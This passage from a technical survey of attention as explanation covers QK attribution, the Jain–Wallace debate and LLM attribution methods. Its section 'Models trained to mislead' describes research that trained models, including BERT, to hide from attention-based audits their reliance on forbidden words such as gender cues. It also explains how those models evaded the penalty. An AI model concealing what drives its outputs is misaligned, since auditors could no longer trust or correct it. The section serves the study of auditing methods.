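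In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found competition of this kind in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each head's output, then looked for rules that describe when an output feature is active. Some rules only require two things to appear in order, such as "If" followed later by "then". Others also require something to be absent. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, but "twitter" draws the head's attention away from "://" and weakens the feature.

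The researchers tested such distractors in the first layer by adding one to the start of texts that activated a feature. The feature weakened as they added more copies. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a simple rule already contained a distractor. The researchers also found a few counting rules. For example, one feature tended to be stronger when "games" appeared several times.

These rules are meant to cover any text, whereas QK attribution explains a head's attention on one prompt. About 100 simple rules described most features well, but they worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to distinguish texts where a feature was most active from texts where it was inactive. Friedman and colleagues also assumed that the same feature attracts a head's attention and supplies the information the head moves, which they acknowledge is not always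 true.

In ACC++, Franco and colleagues account for competition between positions by counting a signal only if it raises the attended position's score relative to the others.

### Position and imperfect features

Rotary position embedding complicates the sum because it makes the QK matrix depend on the distance between two positions. The expansion still works for any two positions, but the potential of a feature pair then applies only at that distance. Franco and colleagues avoid this by applying the rotation to the residual vectors, so they can analyse a single QK matrix per head.

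Leaving out position matters more for some heads than for others. In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) splits each attention score into a part that depends on distance and a part that doesn't, then compares the sizes of the matrices behind them. In four models with rotary embeddings, heads with higher induction scores tended to have a smaller distance-dependent part, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. If Claude Haiku 3.5 is similar, leaving out position is a smaller problem for the heads that copied "Sally" than for the earlier ones that linked "Sally" to "Aunt". Bento measures how strongly a head's parameters allow it to respond to distance, and the head may respond less than that on a particular text.

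The features are also imperfect. Autoencoders can split one concept into many narrow features, which spreads its effect on the score over many small terms. Ameisen and colleagues found no single transcoder feature active on all twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completed with "during". A label may also be too broad, as with the line-width head's feature pairs for years.

Ameisen and colleagues warn that if attention superposition occurs, it could make the QK circuits of individual heads misleading too. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that replace heads with the narrower units of Low-Rank Sparse Attention. The graphs list the main feature pairs for each unit. Those units compute their own attention maps, so the feature pairs explain where the units attend, but the original heads may attend elsewhere or for other reasons.

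## The dispute over attention as explanation

Even if we know why a head attends to a word, we may not know whether its attention weight explains the model's output. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights largely fail to explain individual predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the earlier paper's experiments did not support this conclusion. By the time Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?*, it had produced a vast literature in several research areas, with too little communication between them.

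### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a model rates films from their reviews, and a heat map highlights "terrible" in a negative review. The heat map is plausible whether or not the model used that word. If the model actually relied on the director's name, a faithful heat map would highlight the name, even though that would look like a mistake.

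The difference matters when people act on explanations. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

They also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn which answers to trust, although the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the model works. A test of faithfulness therefore has to compare the explanation with the model's own behaviour.

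### The argument against attention

Jain and Wallace made such a comparison. Their argument has three premises:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. If attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, different weights should lead to a different prediction.
3. In standard models, neither of these holds consistently.

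"Attention is not Explanation" concludes that nobody should present standard attention weights as meaningful explanations. Its first premise is about whether the weights agree with other measures of feature importance, and its second is about whether different weights would have changed the model's prediction.

The models were not transformers. Most were BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and keeps a running state. This gives a vector h_i for each word, and that vector can contain information from anywhere in the text. A single attention layer then combines the vectors:

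α = softmax(s), with s_i = v · tanh(W h_i)

prediction = σ(θ · Σ_i α_i h_i)

Here v, W and θ are learned, and σ turns a number into a probability. Each text has one set of weights α, so it is clear which weights a user would see. In tasks with a question or a second sentence, the scores s_i also depend on that question or sentence. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a passage.

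### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared each input word's attention weight with its gradient-based importance and its leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when the word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation equal to the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

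For comparison, they also tested an "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately, so that no vector contains information from neighbouring words.

| Texts | BiLSTM weights and gradients | Averaging encoder weights and gradients | BiLSTM weights and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
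| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Short stories, two facts needed (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the two measures agree on the order of just over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. A τ of 0.65 means that they agree on a little over four fifths.

Part of the gap between the encoders arises because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed the gradients. In the averaging encoder, a word can then affect the output only through its own vector, so its gradient is its attention weight multiplied by how strongly that vector affects the output. This builds in some agreement between gradients and attention weights. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, but the averaging encoder's correlations were still higher on that measure, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect the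 BiLSTM is the cause, because each of its vectors may depend on every word, while the heat map displays the vector's attention weight on one word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing, but later authors questioned its premise. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) points out that the work assumes an explanation must correlate with existing measures, which may themselves be wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that researchers have found little correlation among a range of such measures. If two measures meant to measure the same quantity disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

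Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as ground truth. They point out that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on one dataset of sentence pairs. They also acknowledge that many irrelevant words could add noise to τ and hide good agreement about the few words that matter most. Requiring attention to agree with these measures is therefore too strong a general test of faithfulness. The result still counts against using attention in these BiLSTMs to rank words by their effect on the prediction.

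### Shuffled and adversarial weights

To test the counterfactual premise, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors h_i and replaced the weights. In one experiment, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts, the change was small even though one word had originally received a large weight.

In the other experiment, they searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the originals that leave the prediction almost unchanged. For two-class tasks, they allowed the predicted probability to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the sets are identical and about 0.69 when no position has weight in both. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

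In one negative film review, a model put most of its attention weight on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time". Adversarial weights highlighted "was" instead. The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set of weights, and shuffling the attention weights typically changed that probability by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

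Attention behaved more as expected for discharge summaries of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction. This is probably because a few words are strong evidence of the diagnosis, and the model misses it without them. For patients without diabetes, very different weights still gave the same prediction.

### Weights as part of a model

Wiegreffe and Pinter have two objections to these experiments. One is that a model computes its attention weights from its vectors, using parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any model would produce those weights. They had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce them.

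The experiment is still useful despite this objection, because swapping the attention weights, like ablation, tests whether the output depends on them. But it cannot show that the swapped weights explain what the model did as well as the original weights do.

The other objection is that existence does not entail exclusivity. Attention may offer *an* explanation without offering the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the model combines their vectors into a single number, so it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same result. (The same freedom makes attention weights non-identifiable in transformers.)

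Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests that keep more of the model intact. They used BiLSTMs and six of the two-class datasets.

The simplest test is to train a model whose attention weights are always equal. Performance is measured by F1, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The maximum F1 score is 1.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
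|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |

Learned attention barely improved performance on the two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

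They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary without adversarial training. The weights were fairly stable on SST but varied widely on texts about patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those texts less striking.

The third test trains a whole adversarial model to keep its predictions close to the original model's and its attention weights far from the original's. This is harder than Jain and Wallace's search because one set of parameters has to work for every text. It still succeeded on IMDB, where the adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original. On Diabetes, the adversary reached a similar divergence of 0.646, but its F1 was 0.690, down from the original's 0.775.

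In the last test, a simple model that processes each word separately is given attention weights instead of learning its own. If those weights mark useful words, they should improve the model's predictions.

| Source of the simple model's weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
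| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model more than the weights that model learned on its own. The adversary's weights were usually much worse than the BiLSTM's, although on Anemia they worked just as well. The Diabetes result is hard to interpret because the adversary there had become less accurate than the original model. The IMDB result is clearer because the adversary predicted as well as the original. Its weights still helped the simple model less than equal weights did.

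This is good evidence that ordinary training produces weights that tend to mark informative words. It doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because weights that help one model need not describe how another works. The architecture also doesn't guarantee informative weights, since the IMDB adversary is a BiLSTM that classifies reviews accurately even though its attention weights indicate little about which words are informative.

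A trained adversary doesn't prove that attention is unfaithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that the proof would also have to assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is doubtful, since two programs can sort a list by different procedures and return the same result. The adversary may compute its answers differently from the original model, in which case a faithful explanation should show different weights.

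### Why so many weights give the same answer

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why the predictions of these models depend so little on the weights. Before σ, the output is a linear function of the weighted sum of vectors. Because the weights sum to 1, it can also be written as

θ · Σ_i α_i h_i + b = Σ_i α_i (θ · h_i + b)

Each bracket is the output the model would give if it attended only to word i. If the brackets for a three-word text are 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, any attention weights give an output between 3.9 and 4.1, and the probability stays at about 0.98.

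Trained BiLSTMs can come close to this. On AG News, the vector at a single word gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89, because the network had spread the information needed for classification across the word vectors before the attention layer. Tutek and Šnajder added a training penalty that kept each word's vector close to its original embedding. The average probability fell to 0.62, and shuffling the attention weights now lowered F1 by 14.6 points (out of 100) instead of 3.9. Without shuffling, F1 fell only from 95.9 to 95.0.

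This helps settle the argument about exclusivity. If the vectors at "waste" and "was" both contain the verdict, either is a sufficient basis for the prediction, and several explanations can be correct. The counterfactual premise therefore fails as a general requirement on explanations. But those explanations are about vectors. The word "was" did not make the review negative, and a heat map that presents the weight as a fact about the word is misleading. The premise remains useful as a check on whether a weight identifies the word responsible.

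Tutek and Šnajder don't claim that their penalty makes attention fully faithful. If shuffling a model's attention weights changes its predictions, the predictions must depend on those weights, but the word with the largest weight may still not be the most important one.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to judging an explanation method as either faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies what the model did, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic who looks hard enough can always find one. They suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. For example, the evidence from discharge summaries suggests that attention is a better guide when the model finds diabetes than when it doesn't.

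### Erasing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set some weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting the largest to zero changes the other two to 0.75 and 0.25.

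Serrano and Smith's main models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. The last attention layer combined one vector per sentence, usually ten or fewer per text. For each text, Serrano and Smith erased the sentence with the largest weight and, separately, a random one. On the four datasets, 8% to 12% of texts had a decision that changed when the top sentence was erased but not when the random one was, and the reverse was much rarer. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision.

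The large weights mattered more than random ones, but usually not enough to change the decision. One reason may be redundancy. If three sentences each show that a question is about sport, erasing one doesn't change the decision even if the model used it.

They therefore also erased weights cumulatively, from the top of a ranking downwards, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often needed fewer than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Redundancy can't explain this, because both rankings were tested on the same texts. But the gradient has an advantage because it estimates the effect of changing a weight,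 which is close to what the test measures.

The encoder again made a large difference. When the attention layer received word vectors that had not been mixed beforehand, decisions changed after far fewer erasures, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance, which is a more moderate verdict than Jain and Wallace's and fits the evidence from both papers.

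### Tasks that need attention

Most of these experiments used tasks with one text and no question. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) argues that attention works differently in such tasks because, with no question to compare against, a word's score depends only on its own vector and fixed parameters. The paper describes such a layer as a gate, which lets more or less of each vector through, and says that its weights do not reflect the model's reasoning.

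They compared tasks by training models with equal weights, and by shuffling a trained model's weights:

| Task | Normal score | Change when trained with equal weights | Change when weights are shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (accuracy, %) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| IMDB (accuracy, %) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, SNLI (accuracy, %) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
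| Questions about CNN articles (accuracy, %) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.7 |

People also judged whether the three most attended words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights they usually were, both for film reviews and for questions about short stories. Shuffling the weights made the three words meaningless in both tasks. Accuracy fell from 98% to 24% on the stories, but only from 91% to 84% on the reviews. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning when the task needs attention.

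The figures show only that the weights carry necessary information, not that a larger weight marks a more important word. In the sentence-pair model, the final classifier receives only the weighted sum of vectors from one sentence, and the other sentence affects the result only through the weights. Fixing the weights therefore removes the other sentence from the computation, and accuracy falls to about 34%, the level of guessing among three answers. Jain and Wallace had also tested such tasks. Compared with their other tasks, agreement between attention and leave-one-out was no better on the CNN questions (0.16) and only a little better on the sentence pairs (about 0.44).

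Calling the layer a gate also proves less than Vashishth and colleagues suggest. A nearly closed gate keeps a vector out of the sum, so its setting is informative about that vector. In the single-text tasks, the weights are a poor explanation mainly because the vectors are interchangeable.

### Models trained to mislead

A person who uses attention to audit a model has to worry about more than accidental errors. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide what they relied on. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

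penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

where m is the total attention on the forbidden words and λ sets the strength. The penalty is 0 when m is 0, 0.69λ when m is 0.5, and 4.6λ when m is 0.99.

One task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had selected the data so that gender was a useful clue, and the forbidden words were those that reveal gender. They tested several architectures, including BERT, which has 12 heads per layer. Because an auditor might check the heads one by one, in one version they penalised whichever head gave the forbidden words the most attention.

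| Task for BERT | Accuracy without the forbidden words (%) | Accuracy, normal training (%) | Highest attention in any head (%) | Accuracy with the penalty (%) | Highest attention with the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | under 0.001 |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
| Sentiment of a review with an unrelated sentence added | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.7 | under 0.01 |

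In the last task, the whole review was forbidden. The model scored above 90%, which it could not have done without using the review, yet almost all of its attention went elsewhere. Attention here means attention from a special marker, whose final vector is the classifier's input.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how simpler models got around the penalty. A BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the weights on the gender words to zero, it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A model that could not mix information between words made the vectors for the forbidden words longer, so that a tiny weight still produced a sizeable contribution. Norm-based analysis could reveal the longer vectors but not the information the BiLSTM had moved.

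Manipulated attention can seem plausible to people even when it is unfaithful to the model's computation. Three graduate students looked at the attention of BiLSTMs that all used gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw normal attention, but none when they saw manipulated attention. They still rated the words highlighted by the manipulated attention 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for normal attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial attention also hid the influence of gender, but it scored only 1.00 because it often put all the weight on one uninformative word.

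These models were trained to conceal their use of certain words, so they are not evidence that ordinary models do the same. But they show that low attention to a word doesn't prove that a model isn't using it, especially if the person presenting the heat map also controlled the training.

### Saliency methods as an alternative

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. In this dispute, the goal is usually to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, and saliency methods are designed for that. Some use gradients, some pass relevance backwards through the network layer by layer, and others remove a word and measure the change. All of them follow the computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle.

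Bastings and Filippova distinguish saliency from sensitivity. Suppose a model's output is 5x₁ + x₂, and the inputs are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The output is more sensitive to x₁, because a small change in x₁ has five times the effect of the same change in x₂. But the current output of 2 comes entirely from x₂. A plain gradient measures sensitivity. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives saliency, which here is 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

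They also point out that researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients could simply use the gradients. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes about one line of code and one extra pass through the model.

Bastings and Filippova's argument is persuasive for the goal they describe, but saliency has its own problems. Removing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the word was important. Some saliency methods have proved unreliable. A single number per word also captures little about how words work together, which often matters more than either word separately. Bastings and Filippova also regard finding out what attention heads do as a legitimate aim, and a saliency score is not enough for that because it doesn't identify the head that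 moved the information.

### From one attention layer to many heads

The correlation of 0.37 comes from BiLSTMs processing film reviews, and there is no reason to expect the same number in a transformer. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention might behave differently. However, some of the reasoning behind the results still applies to transformers.

Attention assigns weights to positions, but the vector at a position may not represent only the word there. In the BiLSTM experiments, attention was a much better guide when the model had not mixed information between words beforehand. A transformer does this mixing in every layer, and *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions whether a vector in a later layer still stands for one word.

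It is also harder to say which of a transformer's attention weights should count as the explanation. A BiLSTM classifier produces one set of weights per text, while BERT's base version produces 144, one per head. In the normally trained BERT that distinguished surgeons from physicians, the gender words received 13.9% of the attention on average across heads, but 99.7% in the head that attended to them most. An auditor who averaged the heads would therefore describe the model very differently from one who looked for the highest weight. Anyone running an agreement test on a transformer must first choose which weights to use, and the result may depend on that choice.

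Researchers learn less from swapping the attention weights of a single transformer head than from swapping those of a BiLSTM's only attention layer. All the information in the BiLSTM has to pass through the weighted sum, whereas a transformer has other routes for it and can also compensate for a changed head through self-repair. Depth may also make predictions less sensitive to the weights. In preliminary tests by Tutek and Šnajder on IMDB, shuffling the attention weights of a normally trained model lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer but only 1.4 with three.

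When Vashishth and colleagues changed many heads together, by shuffling the attention weights in more and more layers of BERT and of a translation transformer, performance fell substantially on all three types of task, including those with a single text. The gate argument doesn't apply to these models, because each position's query comes from the text. So transformers depend on their attention weights as a whole, but this doesn't show that any single attention map is an explanation.

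Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that weights are not free-standing applies more strongly to transformers, since later heads learn to use the outputs of earlier heads. Their evidence that ordinary training produces informative weights is less certain to apply. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) measured how much information each vector contained about the model's output. BiLSTMs with the additive scoring formula above tended to give larger weights to more informative vectors. Dot-product scoring, which transformers use, did this less well. Even where weights do track informativeness, a vector may contain information about the output that the model never used.

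Pruthi and colleagues' warning applies most directly to multi-head attention, because they tested BERT itself and audited its heads one by one. But their BERT model was a classifier, like most of the models in this dispute. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes this limitation and examines the question in models that generate text.

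## Whether attention identifies the inputs that matter in language models

A language model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer produces 1,152 attention maps for one text, and each token of its answer has a row in every map. Identifying from these maps which sentence of a document led to the answer requires reducing all those rows to one number per sentence.

### What averaging discards

The simplest way to combine attention across heads is to average it. Suppose a model has four heads and answers a question from a text with two sentences, A and B. Any attention that isn't on A or B goes to the first token.

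| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Heads 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.325 |

Averaging attention across heads gives every head equal weight and hides differences between them. For example, suppose head 1 attends most to sentence A, but the average ranks sentence B first. If only head 1 affects the answer, sentence A matters most, and the average ranking is wrong.

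In one example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and listed the distances of one player's three field goals. A head in layer 19 attended strongly to those distances in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaged over all heads, attention was highest on a token that had no obvious connection with the answer. In earlier work that the paper cites, averaged attention identified influential text well for some models and very badly for others.

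Averaging attention over the tokens of a passage can similarly hide a token with a high weight. If one token in a 100-token passage gets a weight of 0.3 and the others get almost nothing, the passage averages 0.003. A passage in which all 100 tokens get 0.005 scores higher. *AttnTrace* (2025), a method for finding the text behind a manipulated answer, averages only the tokens with the most attention. If it uses the top five, the first passage scores 0.06 and the second still scores 0.005. Attention can also spread over several important passages, which lowers the score of each, so the method repeats the calculation on random parts of the context that contain fewer of them.

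### Scoring an attribution by deletion

To check a set of scores, researchers need a measure of influence that doesn't come from attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call part of a prompt influential if removing it makes the model's answer much less likely. Their first test, the top-k drop, removes the k parts with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(answer | full prompt) − log p(answer | prompt without the top k parts)

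If the answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its natural log drops by 2.3. A larger drop means the scores identified more influential text.

The second test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), checks all the scores. It removes random sets of sentences, adds up the scores of those that remain, and measures the rank correlation between these totals and the answer's actual probabilities. If sentences A, B and C score 3, 1 and 0, the answer should be more likely with A alone than with B and C together. Other tests keep only the high-scoring text, which should leave the output nearly unchanged if the scores are good.

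Deletion is an imperfect standard because it can miss redundant evidence, and removing every mention of a fact may change nothing if the model learned that fact in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well different methods detect whether an answer came from the supplied text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, methods that score whole passages, including leave-one-out deletion, reached only 0.59 to 0.67. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without the text reached 0.79.

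Deletion tests may also favour attribution methods that themselves work by deletion. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that top-k drop and LDS tend to give better scores to methods that leave out one part at a time. These methods measure influence much as the tests do.

### Controlling how much of the prompt remains

Deleting words also damages the prompt, which can change the output no matter which words are missing. One softer test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, replaces the vectors of the other words with zeros, and averages the results over many random draws.

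In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that this test favors high scores whether or not they are accurate. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, attention scores kept an average of 17 words, while random scores kept 80. The random scores did better on the test, 0.132 to 0.052, because they left more of the review intact.

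They solve this by making every method keep the same expected number of words. They raise each of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words on average without changing the words' ranking. The researchers then repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

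This makes the comparison fairer, but the prompts are still damaged, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. In addition, most methods beat random scores only when the prompt kept more than about half its words.

Under the new test, last-layer attention beat random scores at finding words that preserve the output when kept. In the two smaller models, it was within about 0.01 of random scores at finding words that change the output when removed. In Llama-3.1-70B, it beat random scores on both tasks, and beat all the gradient methods that Huang and Chan had taken from earlier work.

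They also ran an ordinary deletion test, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the model's decision flipped. The table gives the average flip rate over all steps for two tasks, where higher is better. Value Zeroing is an ablation method that zeroes tokens' vectors and measures the effect.

| Model and task | Last-layer attention | Input × gradient | Value Zeroing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
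| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 0.257 | 0.193 | 0.262 | 0.177 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 0.272 | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions about a passage | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.249 | 0.229 |
| Mistral-7B, questions about a passage | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.234 |

On film reviews, attention did about as well as ablation and much better than gradients. On questions about a passage, gradients did better, and attention in Llama hardly beat random scores. Vashishth and colleagues' work on older networks would suggest the opposite, since they found attention more informative when a task included a question. Success with raw attention on one task is therefore not enough to assume it will work on another.

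### Raising attention to function words

Another way to test attention is to change it, as Sagar Dangal and Manoj Shakya did in July 2026 in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They studied function words (here articles, prepositions and punctuation marks), which might help carry context across a sentence. If a model's predictions are worse because these words get too little attention, giving them more should improve the predictions.

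The researchers added a constant between 0.1 and 2 to the attention score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With a constant of 2, attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The researchers report the results in percentage points of "degradation", which they don't define precisely for this experiment.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
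|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | 1.6 points better at distances of 10 to 30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40 to 90 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5 points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's computation but largely doesn't drive it. The experiment is too limited to support such a general conclusion. It used one bias for all heads, so harm in some heads could have cancelled out a benefit in a few others. The largest model had 3.2 billion parameters, and both LLaMA results are based on two seeds. The 5-point loss could easily be noise, because it came with the smallest bias, 0.1, which can raise an attention weight by at most 11%.

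It is also unclear how much attention shifted. The researchers checked the shift only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Even at five tokens, the rise is surprisingly small. In a head that gives function words 20% of its attention, a bias of 2 should raise their share to 65%. The starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, equals the paper's average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may have included words other than function words.

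More importantly, the experiment doesn't test whether existing attention weights identify important words. A head may already extract all the useful information from a word, so that extra attention adds nothing even though deleting the word would make the prediction worse. Another experiment in the same paper suggests this happens. Replacing nearby prepositions with line breaks lowered OPT-1.3B's probability for a target word by 0.088 on average, and at 16 of 21 distances it lowered the probability more than replacing the same number of content words did. OPT-1.3B therefore relied on prepositions, even though extra attention to function words brought no overall benefit.

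The paper's other main evidence comes from a memory test in which the model had to rank the right name above three others from similar sentences. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%, compared with about 25% by chance. Dangal and Shakya argue that this contradicts a link between attention and retrieval, but attention fades faster with distance in the LLaMA model, so its lower score is what we would expect if the link existed. A better objection to the link is that both models did better at longer distances, where average attention is lower. However, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

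### Learning which heads to trust

Instead of averaging heads or changing them all in the same way, Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn how much each one reveals. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), gives each head h a coefficient θ_h and scores a source s, such as a sentence, as

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the head's total attention to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. In the four-head example, suppose head 1 has a coefficient of 0.9 and the others have 0.05 each. Sentence A then scores 0.735 and B scores 0.15, so A correctly comes first.

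To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and hid a random half of the sources from all heads, repeating this 32 times per example. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores predicted how these ablations changed the probability of the answer. This takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but it is done only once. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

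The tests of AT2 covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four summarization and question-answering datasets, and a reasoning model whose final answers were traced to its written thoughts. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients on top-5 drop and LDS. It did about as well as methods that run at least 32 new ablations for every answer. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. Keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest also improved answers to questions that drew on two passages among many distractors.

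AT2's results are the best evidence that attention weights contain usable information about which inputs matter. But AT2 learns from ablations and the tests also use them, which gives it an advantage over averaged attention and gradients. The coefficients are also only predictors, so a head can have a large one because it attends to the same text as the heads that matter, even if its own output has no effect.

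Related methods apply the same approach to other kinds of input and output. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention from every head to predict the effect of hiding parts of an image from a model. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn which heads and other components a model needs for a task, rather than which inputs. Their method averaged 5.6 on the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry.

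### Evidence for the answer or the cause of it

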